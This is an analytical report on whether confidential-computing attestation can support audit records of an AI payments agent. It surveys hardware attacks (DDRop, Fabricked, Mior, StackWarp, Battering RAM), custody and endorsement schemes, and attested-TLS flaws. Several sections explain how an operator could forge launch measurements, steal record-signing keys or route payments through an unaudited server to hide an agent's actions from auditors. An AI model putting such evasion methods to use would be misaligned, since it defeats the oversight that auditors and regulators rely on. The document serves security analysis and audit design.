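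Intel's TDX module, a piece of trusted firmware, measures the virtual machine's initial state and stores the result in a control structure, which the processor encrypts under that virtual machine's own key. TDX also encrypts the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory addresses, and lets only the TDX module manage them. Otherwise a host could swap the page that holds the payments policy for a different one.

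Neither design checks that memory holds the latest value written to it. In the notation used earlier, a processor that writes x₁ and later x₂ to address a sends out E(K, a, x₁) and then E(K, a, x₂). If someone then puts the first ciphertext back, the processor decrypts it to x₁ without detecting the change. Researchers call the missing guarantee freshness, meaning that the processor reads current data, though for a record the same word refers to its date. Wilke's 2025 dissertation examines the shortcomings of deterministic memory encryption without integrity or freshness guarantees.

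### Tampering with memory from outside

BadRAM, an older flaw published in 2025, made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker could use one address to change data that the ownership table protected at the other. Schlüter and colleagues attribute it to a missing check for such aliases in SEV-SNP. Another older flaw, EntrySign, involved microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD's processors checked the signatures on microcode updates so poorly that a server's administrator could load code that AMD had not written. Microcode is one of the few things besides the hardware that SEV-SNP's threat model treats as trusted.

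A check at start-up can catch only aliases that already exist. Battering RAM (2025), from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, creates one afterwards with an interposer, a small circuit board that costs less than $50 and sits between the processor and a memory module. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that, at the flip of a switch, the board redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

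The researchers broke SEV-SNP's attestation by capturing the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replaying it while a malicious one was starting. The secure processor then attested a backdoored machine as genuine, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. On Intel's SGX, the same board gave the researchers read and write access to protected memory, and Intel accepts that an attacker could use this to reach attestation keys. Battering RAM therefore undermines the first premise on Intel machines and the second on AMD machines.

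Neither company plans a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason as for TEE.fail, and so does Intel. Intel also suggests using the cryptographic integrity mode of its memory encryption as protection. This mode is available on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, but Intel describes Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeons with DDR4 memory, so the mode doesn't help owners of the affected machines.

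DDR5 memory uses a redesigned command format, which makes redirecting addresses impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) blocks writes instead. Its interposer makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and hides the error from the processor, which later reads the old data as if it were new.

The parts for one DDRop interposer board cost $159 when the researchers built ten, not counting labour or research. The board runs at full DDR5 speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers, such as the one used in TEE.fail, had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data.

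On TDX, the attack starts when the TDX module sets up a new encrypted page table for a virtual machine that the attacker owns. The module writes empty entries, but the interposer drops those writes, so the page keeps contents that the attacker prepared. The attacker's virtual machine can then map its own memory onto any physical address in the server, including the control structure that holds its launch measurement. De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced that measurement with the measurement of a legitimate program. The TDX module then returned a valid report containing the false value, so a virtual machine with a backdoor passed remote attestation.

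### Why the stronger memory mode doesn't save the record

In TDX's default integrity mode, logical integrity, DDRop let the researchers corrupt other customers' virtual machines too. They switched a victim into debug mode, copied its memory in plain text, and restored the original data so that the victim's attestation status was unchanged. TDX's other integrity mode, cryptographic integrity, is optional and prevents tampering across encryption keys. Each virtual machine has its own key, so this protects a victim from other virtual machines on the same host.

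Cryptographic integrity, the stronger mode, doesn't stop an attacker from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine, because the attacker's page tables and control structure share one key. It is a real improvement for a cloud customer whose main worry is someone else reading their data. An auditor of the payments agent, however, needs protection from the party that runs the virtual machine, which has a motive to falsify the record and would be forging evidence about its own software.

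SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes DDRop's effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited than on Intel, although SEV-SNP also lacks memory freshness.

### Corrupting the ownership table at start-up

Attackers can also divert writes without a circuit board. On AMD's server chips, a network called the Infinity Fabric carries data between the processor cores, main memory and attached devices. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the routes each time the server boots. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted, so AMD relies on the secure processor to check the routes before turning on SEV-SNP.

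Schlüter and colleagues found two faults in this arrangement and called the resulting attack Fabricked. The secure processor didn't check that the firmware had locked the routes. The fabric also applied the rules for attached devices before those for memory when it routed the secure processor's memory writes. Together, these faults let a malicious host divert the writes that fill in the ownership table so that they were lost. Start-up still reported success, although the table was unchanged from how the host had left it.

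In one of two attacks using the corrupted table, the researchers started a virtual machine with altered software and replaced its stored measurement with that of a harmless machine. The secure processor signed the false value every time.

In the other, they turned on debug mode in a virtual machine where it was forbidden. Debug mode lets the hypervisor use the secure processor to decrypt a virtual machine's memory. A quote shows whether debug mode is on, so a verifier can refuse such a machine, but the researchers changed the setting after attestation. They couldn't read the encrypted setting, so they overwrote it with different bytes, which had an even chance of decrypting to "on". Over 1,006 runs, they needed 1.97 tries on average, close to the expected 2, taking 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine can't detect the tries, whether they fail or succeed. If the payments gateway were inside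 it, the host could copy the gateway's record-signing key.

AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior, an attack that some of the same researchers disclosed in November 2026. Mior sends the secure processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team believes that the secure processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return them. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the initialisation checks pass while critical memory protections remain unset.

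In all 1,000 attempts, the team turned on debugging in a protected virtual machine, then read and wrote its memory. In a separate test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation quotes described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, which AMD added to keep the host's software from seeing encrypted memory. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, as well as a suitable plug-in device. Servers that run AI models usually already have graphics cards.

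### A run of bugs or a weak design

Three other attacks target the same part of SEV-SNP. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupts the ownership table during start-up on all three processor generations that support SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the secure processor write values that the attacker chose. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) makes the secure processor and the main cores read different contents from the same memory, which lets a hypervisor forge a virtual machine's protected data.

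These attacks share a cause. The secure processor keeps the ownership table and the measurements in memory outside itself, and it reaches that memory by routes that the untrusted host helps to configure. Each patch closes only one route. Mior succeeded on machines with the Fabricked fix, which is a reason to expect more attacks of this kind until AMD changes the arrangement.

The lack of a similar list for TDX is only weak evidence that Intel's start-up is sounder. Intel supplies signed code to check what the motherboard firmware does, which seems a better starting point. But Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD partly because it publishes some of its source code and documentation, whereas Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. Google Project Zero reviewed TDX and found no weakness against malicious motherboard firmware, but called the lack of source code and specifications an obstacle.

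The attack matters because SEV-SNP is meant to protect a virtual machine from anyone who controls the server's hypervisor and firmware. The Mior team acknowledges that the attack adds nothing on an ordinary server, where those people can already do as they like.

### Changing the program after an honest measurement

StackWarp, an attack disclosed in January 2026, takes place after the launch measurement. The chip measures the right software and signs a true quote, and then the host interferes with the software as it runs.

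Programs keep temporary values and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the current position in it. With hyperthreading, one processor core runs two streams of instructions at once. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented control setting on AMD processors that both streams share. A hypervisor can change this setting from one stream to move the stack pointer of a protected virtual machine in the other by up to 640 bytes at a time. The program then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place. The hypervisor can do this without reading any protected memory.

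In one test, the researchers attacked sudo, the Linux command for running programs as administrator. They made the system report the user's identity number as 0, the administrator's number, so sudo didn't ask for a password. The attack worked in 16 of 20 attempts, each within eight seconds. They also recovered a private RSA key from a single faulty signature. A payments gateway has equivalent weak points because it compares a policy decision with a stored value before letting a call through, and it signs records with a private key. Nobody has reported using StackWarp on such a gateway, but a correct measurement would not protect a virtual machine from it.

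The evidence for the newest processors is less direct than the paper's summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues refer to attacks on fully patched Zen 5 hardware, but the Zen 5 chip they tested is a desktop model, and they mark the SEV attack as not applicable to it. They ran the sudo attack on a Zen 4 server chip. Still, The Hacker News reports that AMD lists its Zen 5 server line among the affected products, so there is little doubt that the flaw extends to those chips. Zhang and colleagues found no comparable effect when they ran the same search on an Intel processor with TDX.

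### The five attacks compared

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Processors tested | Falsified quotes? | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to the memory | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | Yes, on SEV-SNP | None planned |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | None | AMD Zen to Zen 5; sudo attack on EPYC 9124 | Not shown | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
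| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | None | AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Yes | Firmware for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access, plus host software and firmware | $159 in parts | Intel TDX, Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Yes, on TDX in both integrity modes | No simple software patch |
| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a plug-in device | A graphics card or similar | AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Yes | Secure-processor firmware dated August 2026; server makers' updates due from December |

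The Fabricked and Mior teams each tested one processor model. AMD's list of patches shows that Fabricked affected other processors too (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The Mior researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected, but they had no machine of either generation whose firmware they could change.

### Demanding patched firmware

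A quote contains version numbers for the chip's firmware as well as the launch measurement. If vᵢ is the version of component i in the quote and rᵢ is the lowest version that includes the necessary repairs, a verifier can apply the rule

accept only if vᵢ ≥ rᵢ for every i.

When AMD repairs a flaw, the verifier raises the relevant rᵢ.

On AMD, an attacker who can falsify m will still find it hard to falsify v, because each firmware version has its own signing key. Fabricked and Mior alter the stored measurement without giving the attacker a newer version's key, so checking version numbers works against them, except on a chip whose fused secret s has leaked.

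The rule covers only flaws that someone has found and AMD has fixed. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, and the flaw became public in April 2026. In the meantime, a verifier that required the newest available firmware could still have accepted a false measurement. Cautious verifiers fared better with StackWarp, because AMD learned of it in March 2025 and released microcode that July and October, before the public disclosure in January 2026.

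Repairs also take time to reach servers. Dohrmann notes that the secure processor's firmware can be updated while a server is running, but it normally arrives as part of the motherboard maker's package. AMD's firmware for Mior dates from 12 August 2026, while its schedule for giving server makers the corresponding platform firmware runs to December. A verifier that raises its minimum firmware version at once may reject honest operators who are waiting for their supplier, but if it waits for them, it will also accept dishonest operators.

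The motherboard firmware doesn't appear in the launch measurement. Many motherboards only run firmware signed by the vendor, which would stop most outsiders from preparing a server for Fabricked. But SEV-SNP doesn't interact with that protection, so a quote can't show whether a motherboard has it. Cloud providers often design their own motherboards and could leave this protection out.

Some other settings do appear in a quote. For StackWarp, AMD has a feature that keeps the second instruction stream idle while a protected virtual machine runs. The quote shows whether the feature is on, so a verifier could require it. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support the feature, and they recommended that operators turn hyperthreading off.

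There is no rᵢ to set for DDRop and Battering RAM, because the weakness lies in how the processor encrypts memory, and no firmware release adds the missing freshness guarantee. A TDX server can have every Intel update, pass the version check, and still be vulnerable. The verifier could refuse the whole product line, but that would leave few servers to choose from, because Intel's and AMD's current designs both lack the guarantee. Otherwise, it has to accept the machine and assume that nobody has put a board between its processor and its memory.

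### A false measurement in the payments record

Suppose the payments company owns an AMD server without the Mior repair and wants to hide some of its agent's payments. It runs an altered gateway that leaves certain tool calls out of the record, and makes the chip report the approved gateway's measurement for it. The altered gateway commits to its own public key in the quote's field d, as the approved one does. The chip then signs a quote in which the measurement m is false but d is accurate, so the quote ties the approved measurement to a key that the altered gateway controls.

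Every record signed with that key then appears to come from the approved software. cMCP's rule that the private key stays in the TEE doesn't help, because the approved gateway, which enforces the rule, isn't running. The company could copy the key to a laptop and write records there for as long as readers accept the quote.

The record in this example is authentic but inaccurate. The chip did sign the quote recently, and a nonce would still show that. With StackWarp or the debug-mode attacks, the quote is also true, because it correctly describes the software that started, and the record becomes inaccurate later.

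An auditor can contain this failure more easily than a stolen key, because the quote still includes the real firmware version and usually the real chip's identity. Once AMD announces a flaw, the auditor can sort old records by processor and firmware version and doubt only those from affected machines.

To sort old records properly, an auditor has to apply today's minimum firmware version, not the minimum from when the record was made. A verifier could have marked a record from June 2025 "affirming" in good faith, ten months before the Fabricked attack became public. The auditor can repeat the check only if someone kept the attestation quote. The record's date also needs separate evidence, because the software inside the virtual machine writes it. The company could keep one server on old firmware and use it in December 2026 to make a record dated June 2025.

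With DDRop, the auditor can't sort records by version. Records from a TDX server with DDR5 memory are open to doubt from the first day someone could have fitted an interposer. To find that day, the auditor has to know who has had access to the server.

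## The machine is in trustworthy hands

The third premise concerns custody, meaning who physically controls the machine. It requires that nobody who would tamper with the machine has had the chance, and that the machine is the one the relying party has in mind. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual argues in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that people often confuse custody with isolation and measurement, the two things chip makers supply. Until the interposer attacks of 2025, it was still possible to argue that a correct measurement implied an intact machine.

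### What a quote leaves out

A quote usually leads to an identifier for the individual chip, which Intel puts in the certificate that accompanies the quote and AMD puts in the report itself. But an identifier is not an address or an owner's name. As Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out, the attestation looks identical whether the machine is in a large cloud provider's data centre or in a garage. (Flashbots is a company that runs blockchain services inside TEEs.)

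Even a cloud provider's own software doesn't prove that the machine running it is in that provider's cloud. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so the Ritual engineer could have started it on a server in a basement and obtained a quote that looked just like one from Google's cloud. Google has since added a check against this.

Most of the proposed remedies start from the chip's identifier. If u is the identifier, someone who knows where the chip is signs a statement

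e = Sign(endorser's key; u, owner, start date, end date).

The verifier checks that the quote and the statement contain the same u and that the date falls within the period. This check stops an attacker who has extracted a key from their own server, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different u, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has been inside the endorser's building.

### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

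AMD and Intel both treat physical attacks as out of scope. AMD cites the technical paper for SEV-SNP, and Intel cites a 2021 paper on SGX for servers with several processors. Intel decided not to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because they are physical attacks. It advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, but this is hard for an auditor who has never seen the building.

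The exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The company has a contract and can sue. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. To use an interposer there, someone has to get equipment past the guards, fit it to a live server and leave with the data, and several people would probably know. But the TEE.fail attack takes only about 15 minutes, according to the same article, so the protection comes almost entirely from the guards and the honesty of the staff.

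The exclusion works less well when the operator is the party under scrutiny, because the threat model then leaves out the party that the record is supposed to check. If the payments company owns its servers, it also controls the guards, and good security mostly keeps out outsiders who might notice the company tampering with them. An AI developer is in the same position if it uses records from its own data centre to show a regulator, or a rival state, that it ran only approved models.

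Many cases fall between these two. Flashbots gives the example of health institutes that train a shared model on patient data that must stay in a particular jurisdiction. One organisation may run the software, another the host and a third the building, and the institutes may have a contract with only one of them.

### Owners who sign for their machines

Intel's remedy is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular SGX or TDX machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines its format.

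A cloud provider first lists the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys. When a server first starts, it generates a second identifier that a factory reset can replace, and a manifest signed by Intel ties this identifier to the server's processors. The provider then signs a statement that links the resettable identifier to its name, preferably a domain name. Every quote comes with the same identifier, so a verifier can match the quote to the provider's statement.

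POE adds the signer to the trusted parties. The signer and the owner can be different organisations, and Bronk and colleagues let the relying party decide which signers to accept. If the payments company signed endorsements for its own servers, they would be valid but no more useful to the auditor than a list of those servers.

The bigger weakness is that an endorsement can remain valid after the machine has been moved. The format has no way to withdraw a single endorsement, although the issuer can revoke a certificate that covers a batch. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, but Intel's own tool defaults to five years. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe how a data-centre operator could carry an endorsed machine out of the building, after which it would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.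 A factory reset would change the machine's identifier so that it no longer matched the endorsement, but a dishonest operator has no reason to perform one.

Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these endorsements. For AMD, *TEE Anchor* points out that the VLEK, the key AMD offers to cloud providers, already serves part of the same purpose because its certificate ties a report to a particular provider. The VLEK seems to be available only to providers registered with AMD.

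*TEE Anchor* proposes a version that any organisation can use, with ordinary certificates for chip identifiers on Intel, AMD and Arm machines. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests, and the organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. The design assumes attackers never get physical access to the organisation's machines. A customer of a careful bank may accept that assumption, but the bank's auditor can't take it for granted.

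### What the large clouds offer

Microsoft's Azure gives each confidential virtual machine a virtual TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a software version of the small chip that normally stores keys and boot measurements. Microsoft certifies the virtual TPM's key, effectively stating that the machine is in Azure. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that on TDX, the hardware's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and the customer's own system appears only in the virtual TPM. The relying party therefore has to trust Microsoft both to guard the machine and to measure what the customer runs on it.

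Amazon's Nitro is simpler because one signed document, with one certificate chain leading to Amazon, covers both the measurement and the operator. However, no separate chip maker vouches for Nitro, so verifiers must rely on Amazon's word instead of a manufacturer's evidence. Nitro also has no encrypted memory and gives no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Google offered no such statement for ordinary TDX machines until recently. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* now describes two checks. The first looks up the chip's identifier in a public registry of Google's host machines. An entry gives the machine's location and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates; the example entry is from February 2026. For the second, Google writes a hash of the customer's project number, zone and instance number into a field of the quote, so that a quote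 from another virtual machine won't match.

The second check depends on the first, because someone with their own TDX server could presumably write the same hash into that field. Flashbots has already added the registry lookup to its verification software, though it would prefer Intel's format because any hosting company could adopt it.

The registry is less convenient for checking old records. Google's guide describes a signature on the firmware's reference values, but only a downloadable file for the registry entry. To check in December whether a machine belonged to Google in June, an auditor needs a saved copy of the June entry and a reason to trust that copy. The guide also covers only TDX, so it wouldn't help with the payments agent in the TRACE example, which runs on AMD.

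### Witnesses and a second chip

Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance visit servers, check which chip is inside each one, and enter the chip's identifier and location in a registry that several organisations manage together. According to *TEE Anchor*, adding an entry requires a majority vote. zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, describes one session at which participants used random challenges, verified TDX quotes on the spot and compared hashes of their results. The scale was small, with a sixth machine due to follow within weeks.

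Independent witnesses are more useful to an auditor than POE because they don't have to work for the owner. But a visit only shows where a chip was that day. The alliance plans to monitor chips continuously, but when the Ritual engineer reviewed it, it had not deployed this monitoring and outsiders could not yet search the registry.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025), a research paper that shares the alliance's name, proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which uses the server's TPM as a second source of evidence. As Flashbots describes it, the confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key into its quote. The verifier sends a nonce to both the TEE and the TPM, then compares measurements that should appear in both replies. It can also time the replies, since reaching a TPM in another building takes longer. The cloud provider's certificate for the TPM shows whose machine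 it is.

When a customer rents a whole server, DCEA can also check the host's software, which POE does not check. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, who helped design DCEA, think that POE may be enough in an ordinary cloud and that DCEA matters more where the parties distrust one another. DCEA also relies on a TPM, which is another component that can fail. *TEE Anchor* cites TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack that needed no physical access, and reports that a TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence.

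All of these remedies add someone to the trusted parties or put a name to someone who was already among them.

| Remedy | Who joins the trusted parties | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intel POE | The signer, and whoever keeps the owner's inventory | A machine can leave the building while its endorsement is valid |
| AMD VLEK | The cloud provider | Apparently limited to registered cloud providers |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues the certificates | Assumes that the organisation's own staff don't attack |
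| Azure's virtual TPM | Microsoft, as guard and as measurer | The hardware measures Microsoft's layer |
| AWS Nitro | Amazon, in place of a chip maker | No encrypted memory |
| Google's registry | Google | TDX only |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A majority of the members | Few machines, each seen on one day |
| DCEA | The cloud provider and the TPM's maker | Needs access to the TPM |

Knowing which provider signed a statement vouching for a machine is useful even without better technology, because that provider can lose a lawsuit or its customers if the statement turns out to be false.

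### Legal orders to the operator

An honest operator may still have to obey a government. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* focuses on national security letters, which are demands for records that forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The article argues that an operator under orders could capture data as it passes through the network, the hypervisor or the firmware pipeline. If the chip maker also had to hand over its keys, a step the article calls speculative, the TEE would no longer protect anything.

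The number of letters is weak evidence for this. The letters demand records that a company already holds, which is very different from ordering it to fit an interposer or install altered firmware. The article gives no example of either order. Governments may have other powers, but any estimate of this risk is largely guesswork.

Disclosing a record also does not falsify it. A government can read the payments log without making it false, but if it obtains the record-signing key, it can write records of its own.

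Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential virtual machines before moving to Apple, takes a more modest view of the technology. The article quotes Glaze as saying that confidential computing exists to make compelled disclosure too expensive, and that a provider wouldn't steal from its customers because one whistleblower could destroy the business. That deterrent is plausible for a commercial cloud, but much less so for a state-run data centre, whose customers can't leave and whose employees may have no safe way to speak.

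Spreading the work over operators in several countries helps when the record is of a calculation that anyone can repeat. If they all run the same calculation, one honest operator can expose a false result. This doesn't work for a list of payments that happened once. Using more operators also makes the data harder to keep secret, because each one that holds it is another party that can be ordered to disclose it.

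### Seals, cameras and inspectors

If the operator is under suspicion, someone else has to monitor the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) surveys proposals for verifying international AI agreements, including several physical measures. Inspectors could track random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction. They could also install tamper-evident cameras and check them on site. Servers could have enclosures that resist being opened, and inspectors could examine a data centre during construction to rule out hidden rooms.

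Tracking is difficult to extend to the millions of chips already sold. A sophisticated attacker may get around the cameras. Tamper-proof enclosures are still an unsolved engineering problem, and if they also block forbidden workloads, whoever controls the blocking could abuse it.

Many of these proposals are meant to find undeclared chips. A hardware-attested record needs evidence for a narrower claim, that nobody interfered with a particular declared server. A tamper-evident seal suits this purpose because it leaves a mark if someone opens the case, though it doesn't stop them from opening it.

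Someone who steals a signing key with an interposer can remove the interposer afterwards, and the next inspector will find an ordinary server. An inspection is therefore good evidence that no interposer was present at the time, but poor evidence that the key is still secret. The seal has to be in place before the operator's first opportunity to install an interposer and stay there for as long as anyone relies on the machine. This makes repairs awkward, because replacing a faulty memory module means opening the case exactly where an interposer would go.

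For an Intel server that the operator already has, a workable sequence would be to inspect it, perform a factory reset in front of the inspectors, seal it and only then endorse the new identifier. Quotes forged with a key from before the reset would carry the old identifier and fail the check. This partly answers Elod's question about second-hand processors, but it doesn't help if the earlier owner extracted a secret from the fuses, which a reset doesn't change.

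Ruiloba Portilla expects measures from largely independent layers to back one another up. Seals, cameras and visits in an operator's own building are less independent than they look, because they all require the operator to let inspectors in. The operator can end all of them with one refusal, though the inspectors would know about it. One proposal relies less on the operator's building by repeating tests on the declared model in a physically secured cluster. The two sides have to build and guard that cluster together, which is a large undertaking.

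### The right software on the wrong machine

A client can reach the wrong machine even when that machine is in trustworthy hands. Research on attested TLS shows how. In ordinary TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, the server presents a certificate that links its name to its key, so the client knows whose server it has reached. Attested TLS adds a quote, so the client also knows what software the server runs.

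Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft called TLS-a send the attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed both protocols formally and found that the client no longer verifies the server's identity. An attacker on the network can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE, and the client's checks still pass. An attacker who has compromised just one such TEE can divert everyone's connections to it. According to the paper's abstract, the IETF and the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group have acknowledged the attacks.

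SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* conflates diversion with a second problem, relay. In a relay attack, the attacker connects to the genuine server, obtains its evidence and presents it to the client over a separate connection. The client then verifies one machine while encrypting its data for another. An IETF draft on the security of attestation distinguishes the two problems. Diversion is possible when the evidence lacks a unique hardware identifier, while the relay flaw is catalogued separately, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media reports that researchers tried seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection and that none prevented relay. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

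These flaws are common in designs that attest during connection setup. A September draft submitted to the IETF (2026) lists 14 published vulnerabilities in such designs, three of them critical. As of March, Sardar (2026) knew of no attacks on designs that attest after setup.

The client must check the server's name and its software, and both checks must apply to the same endpoint. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a design that keeps the ordinary certificate and attests that the server's key for the current connection came from inside the TEE.

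*TEE Anchor* argues that proof of ownership also deals with the diversion of a client to another machine, because it shouldn't matter which machine the client reaches if both run the same approved software and nobody can attack either physically. That argument is reasonable for a client who wants to keep a secret, but not for an auditor, because two honest gateways with identical software hold different records.

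The payments company could exploit this without attacking anything. It could run the approved gateway on two genuine, sealed and endorsed servers, send most of its payments through one, and give the auditor the address of the other. Each quote would be true, and each record the auditor saw would be authentic, accurate and fresh, but the records would be incomplete because those on the busy server would be missing. Google's instance check could confirm which virtual machine the auditor had reached, but not that the company had no others. The auditor would need an outside source for that, such as a bank that refuses any payment without a record and keeps a list of the keys that signed the records.

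## The reference measurements are right and the verifier is honest

If the chip's key is secret, the chip measured its software accurately, and nobody has tampered with the machine, the auditor of the payments agent knows that a program whose hash begins c9e4b1d2 started on a genuine AMD server. To conclude that this program was the approved gateway, the auditor has to get the gateway's expected hash from someone else. The fourth premise is that this expected hash is right and that whoever compares the two hashes reports the result honestly.

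One bad entry in a list of approved hashes is enough to break this premise, even without an interposer or a flaw in a chip. The bad entry affects every machine that a verifier checks against the list.

### What a reference value is

A measurement comes from the chip, and an endorsement vouches for the chip. A reference value comes from whoever built or approved the software. If R is the set of reference values for approved software, the simplest check is

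accept only if m ∈ R.

Birkholz and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include ranges and limits as well as exact values. The minimum firmware versions that a verifier sets are therefore reference values too, but they are easier to maintain than hashes because one minimum rules out every older version. Hashes have no order, so to withdraw a faulty build of the gateway, someone has to find its hash in R and delete it.

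### Where the address in the TRACE record leads

The payments record gives an address for reference values, but it leads to AMD's certificate service. According to AMD's specification, that service returns certificates and revocation lists, never a virtual machine's launch measurement.

The field's name is partly defensible. The IETF working-group wiki page *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes the service as a distribution point for endorsements but calls the firmware versions inside each certificate "essentially the reference values for a Verifier". The verifier compares these versions with the ones in the quote. AMD issues certificates for whatever versions the caller requests, so a match shows that the certificate belongs with the quote, but not that the firmware is recent enough to be safe.

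Google mixes the terms in the opposite direction by naming its file of expected firmware measurements VMLaunchEndorsement, although the documentation for the *gcbtcbendorsement CLI tool* (2025) describes the contents as signed reference values. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this, since one organisation can fill both roles and send both kinds of statement together. An auditor can't rely on such a file's name and has to look inside for a value to compare with m.

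### Who supplies the values

| Software | Usual supplier of the value | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | AMD or Intel | The version number, against the maker's security notices |
| Intel's TDX module | Intel | Intel's source code and signed binaries |
| GPU firmware and driver | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's signature on the values |
| Virtual machine firmware | The cloud provider | On Google, a signature; on Azure, source code with no link to the binary |
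| Operating system | Its vendor, or the agent's developer | Depends on how the supplier builds it |
| Gateway, agent and policy files | The agent's developer | Everything, if the source is open and the build is reproducible |
| Model weights | The model's developer | The hash of open weights; for closed weights, only the developer's word |

To approve the whole payments system, a verifier needs values from at least four organisations: the chip maker, the cloud provider, the gateway's developer and the model's developer. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) propose a way to divide this work in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*. The draft comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and two security companies. Under their proposal, the platform's vendor sets the values for the kernel and operating system, and the customer sets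 those for its own applications. The customer cannot override the vendor's values, so a corrupt administrator can't approve a modified kernel.

That rule protects the lower layers from the operator, but the gateway is in the layer the operator controls. The value that matters most to the auditor would then come from the company under audit. cMCP is open source, so if the company runs an unmodified release, the auditor could instead get the value from the project's maintainers or compute it from the source code.

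For a closed model, a published hash works as a commitment. It shows that the same weights ran each time, but outsiders can't tell what those weights are. The secrecy sometimes has a good reason. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model and hides the model and scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. An independent auditor checks the measurement against a manifest (a list of approved values). Applicants then have to trust the auditor's judgement that the manifest describes the model the agency announced. Bicakci also stresses that a match shows which model ran but doesn't establish that it scored anyone fairly.

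### A wrong value rejects good runs

In *Open source OVMF binaries*, a thread on Google Cloud's community forum, a user reports that the launch measurements they computed from Google's published firmware files were wrong. (OVMF is a common boot firmware for virtual machines.) The reply from Google's side asks for details and mentions a possible cause. Google's hypervisor had mistakenly included a description of the machine's memory in the TDX launch measurement. That description depends on the machine's size, so the same firmware could produce different hashes on different machines.

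When a verifier rejects an honest record, nobody is deceived, though the operator has to explain the mismatch. The danger is that the verifier's owner may stop the false alarms the quickest way, by copying the unexpected hash from the machine into R, without finding out where the hash came from. R then becomes a list of whatever the machines ran, and the auditor can no longer learn anything from a match.

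### A stale value admits old software

Suppose the gateway's developer fixes a flaw in March but nobody deletes the February build from R. A company that still runs the February build in June gets a fresh quote with a valid signature, and the verifier approves it.

Google's procedure for checking firmware has a weakness of this kind. As Google describes it, the tool reads m from the quote, uses m to construct the address of a signed file, downloads the file, and compares its contents with m. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* gives equivalent steps for AMD machines, where the measurement is the file's name. The lookup finds any release that Google has signed and not removed, however old. A successful check therefore shows that Google released this firmware at some time, and a verifier that requires a recent release has to add its own rule.

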